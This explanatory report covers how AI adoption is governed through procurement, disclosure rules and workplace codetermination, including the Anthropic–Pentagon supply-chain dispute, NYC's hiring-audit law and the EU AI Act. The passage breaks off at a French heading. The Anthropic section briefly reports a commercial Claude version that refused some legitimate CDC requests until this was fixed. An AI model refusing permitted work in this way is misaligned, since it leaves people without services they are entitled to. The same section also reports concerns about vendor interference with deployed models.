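| Instrument | Who wrote it | What it asks for | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorandum M-25-22 (April 2025) | White House budget office | Competition, portable data, no training of commercial models on non-public government data without consent | Instruction to federal agencies |
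| Memorandum M-26-04 (December 2025) | White House budget office | Language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral | Instruction to federal agencies |
| Clause 552.239-7001 | General Services Administration | Safeguards for government data in language models | Proposed, not final in July 2026 |
| EU model clauses (2025 version) | Procurement specialists and lawyers in a network that the European Commission supports | Good data, documentation, human oversight, help with explaining decisions | Voluntary |
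| GovAI Coalition templates | Staff of local governments | A fact sheet from the vendor, contract terms on incidents and audits | Voluntary |
| IEEE 3119 (2025) | Volunteers in an engineers' association | A process for buying AI, from defining the problem to monitoring the contract | Voluntary |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | Experts from national standards bodies | A system for managing AI within an organisation | Voluntary, with certification |

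The two White House memoranda have the clearest democratic authority because officials wrote them for an elected president, so they also reflect that president's values. M-26-04 implements an order against what Donald Trump calls "woke AI". M-25-22 replaced a memorandum from the Biden administration, and a later president could replace it just as easily. Elections are meant to allow such changes, but the changes leave a claimant who relies on a purchasing rule with weaker protection than one who relies on a statute.

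On 6 March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs a catalogue of approved products for federal agencies, released a draft contract clause for comment, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. GSA used the comment process for updating its catalogue instead of formal rulemaking, according to Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026). The clause would have overridden sellers' own licence terms, according to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026), and commenters originally had two weeks to respond. GSA later extended the deadline to 3 April, as reported in GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026).

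The first draft of the GSA's AI contract clause would have given the government a licence to use a contractor's system "for any lawful Government purpose". A revised version of 17 June pulls back from this. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists other changes that favour contractors, including an exception for trade secrets and a limit on what they must pay when the government stops using a system. The clause was still a proposal on 20 July, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). Anyone could comment on the drafts, but contractors had law firms advising them on why they should, while a veteran whose disability claim might go through such a system probably never heard of the clause.

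Another gap in the March draft was its definition of an AI system, which came from a 2022 statute and excluded common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors. The clause could therefore have missed a common kind of adoption, in which AI features arrive through software updates.

The GovAI Coalition's templates are voluntary, and cities in the interview study mostly planned to use only the parts that mattered most to them. That flexibility helps a small city get started, but a vendor that dislikes a question can hope the next city will leave it out. The EU's model clauses likewise bind a vendor only if a public buyer adds them to its contract.

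People outside government and industry can help write standards. IEEE working groups accept volunteers, and consumer groups can join the national committees behind ISO standards. But writing a standard takes years of unpaid meetings, and someone who has just lost her benefits can't attend them as part of her job, as engineers, consultants and company staff often can.

Private buyers mainly use certificates and questionnaires. The insurer could ask whether its vendor has ISO/IEC 42001 certification, which means an outside auditor has checked how the vendor manages AI. The standard requires an organisation to consider how its systems affect individuals and society, but certification doesn't show that the call-scoring software treats agents with strong accents fairly. The insurer could ask about accents directly in a questionnaire, but its security and legal staff would normally write the questions,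 and they are more likely to ask about data breaches and lawsuits. The vendor also supplies the answers itself, and the insurer has no duty to show them to anyone.

### Letting affected people into the purchase

The purchases Johnson and colleagues describe took place mostly between city staff and vendors. Some cities require the elected council to vote on every contract, which at least gives residents a chance to object, while others require no council vote. Cities with surveillance ordinances already had ways for residents to review certain technologies. Johnson and colleagues call for more research on how the public could respond to a proposed system, and dispute it if necessary, before a city buys it.

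Residents could probably contribute most at the start. People who advise benefit claimants know which honest claims tend to look suspicious, and the council could ask them to help write the specification and set the limit on wrongful flags. They could also help monitor the software later, since claimants come to them when something goes wrong. Including them in scoring the bids would be harder because bids contain confidential prices and technical details, although a council could pay a few representatives and have them sign the same confidentiality agreements as its staff.

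Cal State's purchase of ChatGPT Edu shows why the stage at which people participate matters. Students and faculty sat on the committee that helped define the need, but students and staff generally had no chance to ask whether it was a good product at a fair price.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, insisted on limits of public importance in a contract with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The department refused to accept them.

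The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won an agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. Its terms allowed the military to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic could not see how the military used the model and had no technical means of enforcing the terms.

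In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would either declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. He was thus threatening to treat the company either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

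On 27 February, after Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. On 3 March he formally designated the company a supply chain risk.

#### What each side argued

Hegseth made the government's main argument, accusing Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations. He said such decisions belonged to the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives". Officials also said they could not rely on a supplier that might interfere. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research, said Anthropic had proposed that the military call it in real time to ask for an exception to its limits. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a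 contractor's use of Claude in an operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports that Anthropic gave the court linked this to the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

Anthropic argued partly from its knowledge of Claude, which it did not think was reliable enough to kill people without human control. It also thought AI had made possible forms of surveillance that existing law did not foresee. It accepted that the military, not companies, makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor.

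The parties also disputed whether Anthropic could sabotage a system in use. The California court found no evidence that the company could reach, change or shut down a model once the military had installed it. The government's argument was stronger for later versions, because each new Claude comes from new training that Anthropic controls, and training affects which requests a model refuses. In 2025 an ordinary commercial version refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. But the Pentagon tests each new version before using it, and it did not explain in its memorandum on the risk why testing would not be enough.

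#### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had based the designation on two laws, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin in California set aside the designation under the first law, which Congress passed in 2010 out of concern that adversaries would attack military systems. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and exceeded its authority under the law. The day after the designation, Michael had written to Amodei about a new contract, saying "we are very close here", which was hard to reconcile with fear of a saboteur. Lin noted that nobody disputed the Pentagon's freedom to choose another vendor.

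On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under the other law, from 2018, by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny reports that the majority read this law as covering any supplier that might manipulate a product to deny its use. The majority held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law was aimed at subversion and deceit and did not cover a contractor that was open about its restrictions.

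A federal court ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and barring its use in defence work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided whether to do so by 20 November. Morse expects it to grant the rehearing because it has reversed panel rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

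#### Who should set the limits

The government has a strong democratic case. Generals answer to elected leaders whom voters can remove, but voters can't remove Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. If vendors' terms set the limits on military use of AI, the army's powers over citizens would change whenever it changed supplier, and a vendor could as easily impose a bad limit as a good one. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues that a company is free to criticise the government and decline its business, but should not sell the military an essential product and keep control over lawful uses of it.

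But "any lawful use" protects the public only as well as the law does. Congress wrote most surveillance law when reading everyone's messages would have taken far too many people. If AI removes that limit, the Pentagon was relying on Congress not having addressed the question, much as an employer does when it starts scoring every call. Pentagon officials serve an elected president, but they are not the legislature. Congress could settle the matter by prohibiting or permitting such surveillance, and vendors' opinions would then matter little.

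A company's right to refuse a sale needs much less justification than a power to govern, because the buyer can go elsewhere. Hegseth himself said the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. Terms of use are harder to defend once a buyer depends on the product. The Pentagon gave itself up to 180 days to remove Claude, and a vendor that enforced its terms in the middle of an operation would have real power over the outcome. That was a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another vendor, but it doesn't justify making a company that sells boots to the military stop using Claude for its accounts.

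The punishment also weakens procurement as a channel for anyone's values. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. A vendor facing that threat can hardly say its product is unsafe for some purpose, even when it knows the product better than the buyer does.

The Americans whom the military might have watched had no part in the negotiations. They could not have sued over the contract as Anthropic did over its exclusion, and they learned of the terms because the two sides quarreled in public. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs for Anthropic from civil liberties groups, former judges, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google, and one for the government, from Thayer. These groups could try to persuade the judges, but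 the judges were deciding what the secretary may do to a supplier, not whether the military should use AI to watch Americans.

### Public buyers under the four tests

Procurement standards cover the most people when the buyer is public. If a public agency limits how often its software may wrongly flag claimants, the limit protects every claimant, including those who are too ill to attend a meeting or have never heard of the software. But it protects nobody if the agency gets the software free or through an update and doesn't review it.

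A formal tender usually becomes public before the buyer chooses a product. A claimants' group could read the specification in time to object if it was watching for the tender and understood what the document left out. Purchases on an employee's card come with no public notice, and vendors' secrecy can leave even the buyer uninformed.

Residents influence procurement mostly indirectly, by electing the people who oversee the buyer. In some cities, those elected officials also vote on the contract. Claimants can seldom change a specification or stop a purchase unless the buyer invites them to.

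Good contract terms make adoption easier to reverse. A council that can export its data and end the contract without a large penalty can act on a problem that claimants discover. The Pentagon's break with Anthropic shows that a determined buyer can order even a widely used system removed within months. But the Pentagon acted for its own reasons, and claimants have no way to make a council equally determined.

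### Private buyers under the four tests

People outside the firm learn almost nothing about private procurement. The insurer's agents and callers will not see the specification, the vendor's answers or the contract. They have no influence over the purchase unless the insurer offers it or employment law requires it. Their elected politicians don't supervise the purchase either.

The insurer's procurement standards cover the problems it regards as its own. It will want to avoid a data breach, and that also protects callers. It may ask about discrimination because an agent could sue. It has less reason to ask whether the software makes the job miserable, as long as agents keep coming to work. An exit clause lets the insurer drop the software if it stops saving money, but agents can't use the clause to stop the software from scoring them.

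Public buyers could also improve private purchases. If enough governments refused to buy software unless vendors reported separate error rates for different groups, vendors would have to measure those rates. A private buyer, such as an insurer, could then ask for the same figures, and a vendor that sold the same product to a city would find it hard to claim that the figures didn't exist.

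## Disclosure of AI use to workers, customers and the public

A rejected job applicant can't use the error rates a vendor gave the buyer if she never sees them or doesn't know that software read her application. Disclosure rules require the buyer to tell people about a system but don't stop the buyer from using it.

Disclosure is meant to work in steps. The organisation publishes information, people notice it, understand it and act on it, and the organisation responds by changing or dropping the system. Some people are lost at every step. Suppose 10,000 people apply to companies that screen applications with software, spread evenly among them. If half the companies post a notice, 5,000 applicants could see one. If a fifth of those applicants notice it, half of those who notice it understand it, and a tenth of those who understand it act, then 50 people act. Requiring every company to post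 a notice would only raise the number to 100, and no company would have to respond to them.

How likely disclosure is to have an effect depends on who receives it. A notice to an individual reaches the person concerned, but usually when she already needs the job or service, and she has to act alone. A notice to a workforce reaches people who know each other and may have a union. A public register lists an organisation's systems where anyone can look them up. Few benefit claimants will read a register, but a journalist or an advice charity can read it on their behalf.

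### New York City's law on hiring software

New York City was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, covers private employers and city agencies that use what it calls automated employment decision tools to hire or promote people. They must have an independent auditor test the tool every year. They must also post a summary of the results online and tell candidates that they use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics it assesses.

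The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If the tool passes 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 35 divided by 50, or 0.7. Under a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to look for discrimination. Local Law 144 would require the employer to publish the 0.7 but wouldn't stop it from using the tool. The city relies on applicants to avoid companies with bad figures, and on companies to buy fairer tools so that they don't lose applicants.

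Employers largely decide whether the law applies to them. It covers a tool only if the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. A company that gives the software's score 40% of the weight and an interview 60% has no duties to applicants under the law, but if it swaps the weights, it must have the tool audited and notify applicants. Applicants can't see the weights, so they can't tell whether the law covers the tool.

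According to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the New York City law's first months, an employer has to provide an alternative to the software only where another law requires it, for example for a disability. Most applicants can ask for a person to read their application, but if the company refuses, they can only accept the software or apply somewhere else. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) overstates what the notice offers when it describes a right to "opt out" by requesting another selection process or an accommodation.

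### What 391 employers posted

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students at Cornell University posed as job seekers between 24 October and 9 November 2023. They spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages.

| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
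| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers posted both. These counts don't show how many employers broke the law, because an employer with no audit online might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law doesn't cover it, or might be hiding the results. The study calls this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can't tell whether a missing document is a violation. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

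The students also didn't submit applications, so they couldn't see notices that employers send later by email. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, and those companies may use different software from a warehouse or a fast-food chain.

The study is better evidence of how hard the documents are to find and use. The students clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit, and often ran out of time. Only 31% of the documents they thought might be audits were audits. None of the audits explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply, and only three notices mentioned what kinds of data the tool used. One employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool. Consumer Reports, one of the organisations behind the study, concludes in *New Research* that job seekers can't be expected to find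 or use the disclosures the law requires.

The published results were good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But *Null Compliance* also reports that auditors interviewed for a companion study thought many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that line. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Auditors see only their own clients, so this is weak evidence about the whole market, but it fits the incentives. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.7 gives federal regulators and applicants' lawyers evidence against it. If it keeps the audit private, it risks a fine of at most $1,500 per violation per day, and only if the city finds out. Employers with the most biased tools therefore have the most reason not to publish their audits, even though those are the tools applicants most need to know about.

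The law may still have done some good. One company told the researchers that it used these tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City, to comply with the law. Its applicants there avoided the software without having to read a notice.

### The comptroller's audit

The city's consumer and worker protection department enforces the law by responding to complaints. The law gives it no power to start its own investigations, and applicants can't sue. An applicant who doesn't know that software rejected her wouldn't know to complain, and *Null Compliance* reported no known complaints when it was published.

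In December 2025 the New York State comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the department's enforcement of the law "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, his staff examined enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The department had reviewed the audits posted by 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same audits. They also made test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's helpline, and 75% never reached the department. The department's reviewers hadn't used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

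The department accepted most of the recommendations. It agreed to route complaints properly, train its staff and, where appropriate, interview employers and have them demonstrate their tools. Demonstrations could help a lot, because an inspector who watches a recruiter at work may learn how much the recruiter relies on the score. Better complaint routing will help less while applicants don't know they have anything to report.

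In August 2026, two employment lawyers, Cunningham and Witt (2026), were still warning employers about the gaps the comptroller had found. They also describe a different approach in Illinois, where amendments to the state's Human Rights Act took effect in January 2026. The amendments require employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and prohibit using it in a discriminatory way, so an applicant's protection doesn't depend on a bad figure deterring other applicants.

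### What organisations in the EU will have to disclose

The EU's AI Act puts duties on deployers, meaning organisations that use an AI system under their own authority. Most of these duties concern "high-risk" systems, which include those for listed sensitive uses such as hiring, managing workers and deciding on public benefits. The table uses the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act.

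| Duty | Who owes it | Who gets the information |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before using a high-risk system at work (Article 26) | Employers | The affected workers and their representatives |
| Notice that a high-risk system is in use (Article 26) | Deployers of listed systems that make, or help to make, decisions about people | The people concerned |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27) | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance | A supervisory authority |
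| Registration of use (Article 49) | Public authorities and those acting for them | The public, except for uses in policing, migration and border control |

Under these rules, an insurer that used AI to score its agents' calls would have to tell the agents and their representatives beforehand, because monitoring workers' performance is on the list. It probably wouldn't have to tell the callers, since the software isn't helping to make decisions about them. If the software also inferred callers' emotions from their voices, the insurer would have to tell them too, because Article 50 requires deployers to tell people when they are exposed to emotion recognition.

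The main employer in a remote town would have to tell applicants that it uses software to screen them. It would not have to register its use of the software or offer applicants another way to apply. The vendor has to register the product, so an applicant could learn from the EU's database that it exists, but not which employers use it.

An impact assessment describes how the deployer will use the system, for how long, whom it may harm and how, who will oversee it, and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. Article 27 doesn't require the deployer to ask the affected people for their views. The deployer sends the results to the supervisory authority, but only public authorities have to put a summary in the database. A council's claimants could therefore read a summary of its assessment, but these articles give a bank's customers no right to see the bank's.

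A company that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The list of provisions that carry this fine omits Article 27, but member states can set their own penalties. They also decide how far public authorities can be fined.

### What the 2026 amendment changed

None of the high-risk duties in Articles 26 and 27 applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but that July the EU postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the list of sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The reason given in the amendment is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

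The new dates cover only three sections of the relevant chapter, and Article 49, which sets out the duty to register, is in another. On a literal reading, that duty has applied since August 2026. But the rules that define a high-risk system don't apply until December 2027, so it is hard to see what anyone would have to register before then.

The amendment hardly changed what deployers must disclose. It left Articles 26 and 49 as they were. Under Article 27, a deployer can now refer to its data protection assessment, or copy parts of it, instead of repeating the work. That seems reasonable, provided the earlier assessment covered more than privacy.

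The amendment gave vendors a more significant concession. A vendor whose system is on the list can avoid the high-risk rules by deciding that the system poses no significant risk. It must still register the system and state which exemption it is using, but it no longer has to summarise its reasons in the database. National authorities can ask for the full assessment, but a claimants' group that suspects a vendor of exempting itself too easily will have less information.

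The delay may also exempt many systems permanently. Under Article 111, the Act applies to high-risk systems that were on the market before the starting date only if their design later changes significantly. According to the amendment, this exemption covers every copy of the same type and model. If a vendor first sells a hiring system in November 2027, a company that buys it in 2029 won't owe applicants a notice under Article 26 as long as the design stays the same. Moving the starting date from August 2026 to December 2027 gave vendors sixteen more months to put systems on the market that qualify for this exemption.

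Despite the exemption, vendors and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. AI vendors also update their products often, so many products will probably lose the exemption, depending on which updates authorities consider significant. But a private buyer that wants to avoid the duties has a reason to choose an older system and leave it unchanged.

### Colorado's narrower law

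Colorado's 2024 AI Act would also have gone beyond notice by requiring organisations to assess the impact of high-risk systems and take steps to prevent them from discriminating. On 14 May 2026, weeks before the law was due to take effect, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement. The new law drops the impact assessments (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026) and the duty to prevent discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026).

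Colorado's new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about people. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* lists its main elements as transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review. A summary by the news aggregator Particle also mentions a plain-language explanation and a right to correct wrong information. The state's attorney general has until 1 January 2027 to write detailed disclosure rules, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), the law takes effect the same day unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's AI company delays it.

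Compared with the 2024 law, the new one requires organisations to find fewer problems themselves and leaves more for the people affected by their decisions to find. This helps someone whose file contains a mistake, because she can recognise it and ask for a correction. It helps much less against discrimination, because a woman who gets a rejection and an explanation can't tell from them that the tool rejects women more often than men. That pattern shows up only when someone compares hundreds of decisions.

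Still, Colorado's legislators did consider the subject. They passed strict duties, set up a bipartisan committee to reconsider them and then removed them. Goodwin links the change to worries about overregulation and to the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws. Coloradans who think a company should have to test its system for bias now have more reason to complain about the legislature than about the company.

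### Lists of government systems and layoff notices

New York City also keeps a public list of its own algorithms. Local Law 35, which is separate from the hiring rules, requires an annual report on the tools that city agencies use. City & State (2026) reported in August that the city relies on agencies to report which AI systems they have. Responding to a report by the state comptroller, a spokesman for the city's technology office said that the list published in March contained a record number of tools.

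A record total could mean that agencies bought more tools or that they reported more of the ones they had. It doesn't show how many tools are missing from the list, and the hiring notices have the same weakness. Readers of similar lists from the British, Dutch and US federal governments can't count the omissions either. To find omissions, someone would have to compare the city's list with another source, such as city payments to software vendors, but that would still miss free tools and features added through updates.

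Since March 2025, New York State has required companies that notify it of large layoffs to say whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to them and, if so, to name the technology. TheWrap's *New York Becomes First State to Require Employers Disclose* describes this as the first such rule in any state. Gutstein and Uddin's *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs* (2025) explains that the notice is generally due 90 days in advance. The requirement applies, for example, to layoffs of 250 full-time employees, or of 25 if they make up at least a third of the staff at a site.

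After a little over a year, more than 160 companies had filed notices and none had blamed technology, according to the National Law Review. If each of 160 layoffs had a 2% chance of involving AI or automation, and every company answered truthfully, the chance that none would report it would be about 4%. So either technology played a part in very few of these layoffs or some companies didn't disclose it.

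The lack of reported AI layoffs in New York could mean that few have happened or that companies aren't disclosing them. Few businesses in the Census Bureau's survey said that AI had reduced their employment. But Briefly's *No Company Has Admitted to Replacing Workers With AI in New York* says that companies that have boasted of handing work to AI may fear that admitting they replaced people with it would harm their reputations. It also notes that economists find layoffs hard to trace to technology, because companies can take decades to reorganise around it. An honest manager who cuts 30 jobs after a bad year, partly because software now does some of the work, may not know whether to tick the box disclosing AI's role.

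The company reports its own motives on the form, and nobody else can check them. A factual question would be harder to dodge, such as whether the company had bought software in the past two years that does any of the dismissed workers' tasks. The answer wouldn't prove the software caused the layoffs, but a union could ask about it.

### Whether telling people is enough

Defenders of disclosure argue that people can protect their own interests once they know how AI is being used. Applicants can avoid companies with biased tools, customers can switch, and voters can punish a council that uses bad software. The government doesn't have to decide which systems are acceptable, and a company whose customers are happy can keep using its systems. Disclosure can also work even if some people ignore it. Most customers of British supermarkets never campaigned against GM ingredients, but the supermarkets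 dropped the ingredients because they feared the customers who did.

This argument is strongest when somebody has both the time to read the information and the power to use it. In *Null Compliance*, for example, 155 students following the same instructions worked out how employers were responding to the law, which hardly any applicant could have done alone. Legislators elsewhere could learn from their results.

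One argument against disclosure is that some people can't go elsewhere, such as benefit claimants or applicants in a town with one large employer. Even when they are told about the software, they have no way to refuse it, so applying doesn't amount to consent. Disclosure may even leave them worse off, because the organisation can then say that they knew about the software and applied anyway.

A notice can be useless even to people who do have a choice. *Null Compliance* cites an estimate that reading the privacy policies people meet online would take each person hundreds of hours a year. It also cites research in which statements promising equal opportunities reduced applications from minority job seekers, so a well-meant notice can put off the people it is meant to protect. And an applicant who learns that a tool has an impact ratio of 0.7 can't tell whether the recruiter who would otherwise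 read her application has a worse one, because no law makes companies publish recruiters' ratios.

Both sides can be right, because they expect disclosure to do different things. Disclosure can put pressure on an organisation through a few well-placed readers, even if no individual notice amounts to consent. That pressure is weak where people can't leave, and there a notice should come with a right they can use. Colorado's human review is a modest example, since it lets a rejected person reach somebody who may be able to change the decision. New York City's notice gives most applicants no such right.

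### Disclosure under the four tests

| | Notice to an individual | Notice to a workforce | Public register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Often comes when she already needs the job or service | Before use, under the EU's rules | Open to anyone, but readers can't see what is missing | 
| Influence | She can leave, complain or use a right to review if she has one | Workers can object together | Journalists, charities and voters can apply pressure |
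| Coverage | Only people whom the organisation thinks the rule covers | Current workers, not customers or applicants | In the EU, public authorities' uses but not private companies' |
| Reversibility | Hardly any effect | Depends on what workers can negotiate | Can provide evidence for a later challenge |

Disclosure works best as a way to inform people, but it can come too late to affect the purchase. The EU's rule requires employers to tell workers before using a high-risk system, but not before buying one. Unless national law requires earlier notice, the insurer could sign a three-year contract in January, set up the software in the spring and tell its agents the week before scoring begins. By then it would have to pay for the software even if the agents objected. In some countries, works councils have a right to hear about such plans sooner.

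How much influence disclosure gives people depends almost entirely on what other options they have. The same notice about AI call scoring helps call-center agents with a union more than agents without one, and it does very little for a caller whose insurer has no serious competitors.

Disclosure rules are weakest for people outside the organisation. Rejected applicants get a notice only if the employer decides the law applies, and callers may get none. Registers could help because they don't depend on finding each affected person, but the EU's register leaves out uses by private companies, and New York City's covers only city agencies.

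None of these rules requires an organisation to stop using a system that people dislike. A register could still make purchases easier to reverse if it included each contract's end date, so that opponents could organise around that date as they did at Cal State. The EU asks public authorities for their contact details, a link to the vendor's entry and summaries of their impact assessments, but not for the contract's end date.

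## Consultation and bargaining in the workplace

An insurer that tells its agents about call-scoring software a week before using it has informed them, but they may be unable to change its plans. Its other duties to them depend largely on where they work. A French insurer would have to ask an elected staff committee for its opinion and wait for the answer. A German insurer would need its works council's agreement or an arbitrator's ruling.

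| Right | What the employer must do | If the two sides disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Tell workers about the system before using it | The employer decides |
| Consultation | Explain the plan and wait for the representatives' opinion | The employer decides after hearing them |
| Bargaining | Negotiate with a union | The employer may go ahead once talks fail, but the union may be able to strike |
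| Codetermination | Reach an agreement with the employees' elected body | An arbitrator decides |

Stronger rights, such as the right to refuse software, depend on weaker ones, such as the right to be informed about it. A works council that doesn't understand the software it can refuse will tend to reject or approve everything. An employer that needs the council's approval also has a reason to explain its plans early.

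Unions first won rights to consultation and bargaining over computer systems in Scandinavia in the 1970s. In 1975, after the Norwegian metalworkers' union studied computer control of machine tools, Norway's main union and employer confederations signed a national agreement. Employers had to explain planned computer systems in language that non-specialists could follow, and staff could elect a representative to deal with these systems. Sweden passed a law in 1976 that requires employers to negotiate with the union before deciding on important changes at work, when plans are easiest to change. Employers can still decide alone if the talks fail.

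### How codetermination works in Germany

Employees can elect a works council in any German establishment with at least five permanent staff. The *Works Constitution Act* (2001), in the Federal Ministry of Justice's official English translation, sets out what an insurer, for example, would have to do to score its agents' calls.

While planning any new working procedure that uses AI, the insurer has to tell the council about it and hand over the relevant documents. It must discuss the effects on employees with the council early enough for the council's objections to influence the plan. The council can call in an outside expert at the insurer's expense. For other subjects it has to show that it needs one, but since 2021 the law has assumed this need whenever a council has to assess AI. The two sides still have to agree on the details.

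The insurer then needs the council's agreement before it switches the software on. Section 87(1) no. 6 gives the council a right of codetermination over "the introduction and use of technical devices designed to monitor" employees' behaviour or performance. As Noerr's *Can the works council act as an employer* explains, the Federal Labour Court has long held that this covers any device suitable for monitoring, even if the employer buys it for another purpose. So the insurer would need the council's agreement even if it only wanted to find out why callers were angry, as long as the software could show how each agent performed. The council has a separate right over bonus rates and new methods of pay, so it could accept the scoring but oppose linking it to bonuses.

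If the two sides can't agree, either can take the dispute to a conciliation committee. Each side appoints the same number of members, and the labour court appoints an independent chair if they can't agree on one. Suppose each appoints two. The insurer's two vote to let the scores determine a fifth of the bonus, and the council's two vote against. The chair doesn't vote in the first round. After further discussion the committee votes again, and this time the chair can break the tie, perhaps in favour of a compromise in which a low score counts only after a supervisor has listened to the call. The decision binds both sides. They have two weeks to challenge it in court on the grounds that the committee exceeded its powers.

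The works council can hold up the software until it agrees or the committee rules, but it doesn't have a veto. The committee's chair can side with the insurer, the committee has to consider the interests of the business, and the council may not call a strike. The insurer pays for the committee, and if it signs a three-year contract before talking to its council, it may also have to pay for software it can't use.

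Section 87 also leaves out much of what worries people about AI. If software can replace ten of the insurer's claims assessors, the council can't use its right over monitoring to save their jobs. The law firm Covington (2026) advises employers to examine each AI system separately, because some of the council's rights apply only to certain uses.

Austria has a stronger rule for the most intrusive systems. According to Eurofound's *Austria* (2023), an employer needs the works council's consent for any control system that affects human dignity, and using one without an agreement is illegal.

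### ChatGPT through private accounts

A January 2024 ruling by the Hamburg labour court shows one way AI can enter a German workplace without codetermination. A company wanted its employees to be able to use ChatGPT. It published guidelines and a manual on its intranet and told employees to label work they had produced with AI. According to the law firm SKW Schwarz, the company provided no accounts, so employees could use ChatGPT only through private ones at their own expense. The works council for the company's group asked the court to stop this, and the court refused.

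According to an account published by SHRM, an association of personnel managers, the court found that the guidelines concerned how employees did their work, which an employer can decide alone, and not their general conduct in the workplace, on which the council has a right of codetermination. The court also found that the private accounts did not count as a device for monitoring staff, because the company had not installed ChatGPT on its equipment. Bird & Bird, another law firm, adds that employees used ChatGPT voluntarily and only through a browser.

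The ruling fits the purpose of the right, because an employer that can't see into private accounts can't use them to monitor anyone. The council would have had a much better case if the company had bought business accounts with logs managers could read. But the ruling rewards an arrangement that is worse for employees in other ways, since they pay for a tool they use for their employer's benefit.

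### French courts and the pilot phase

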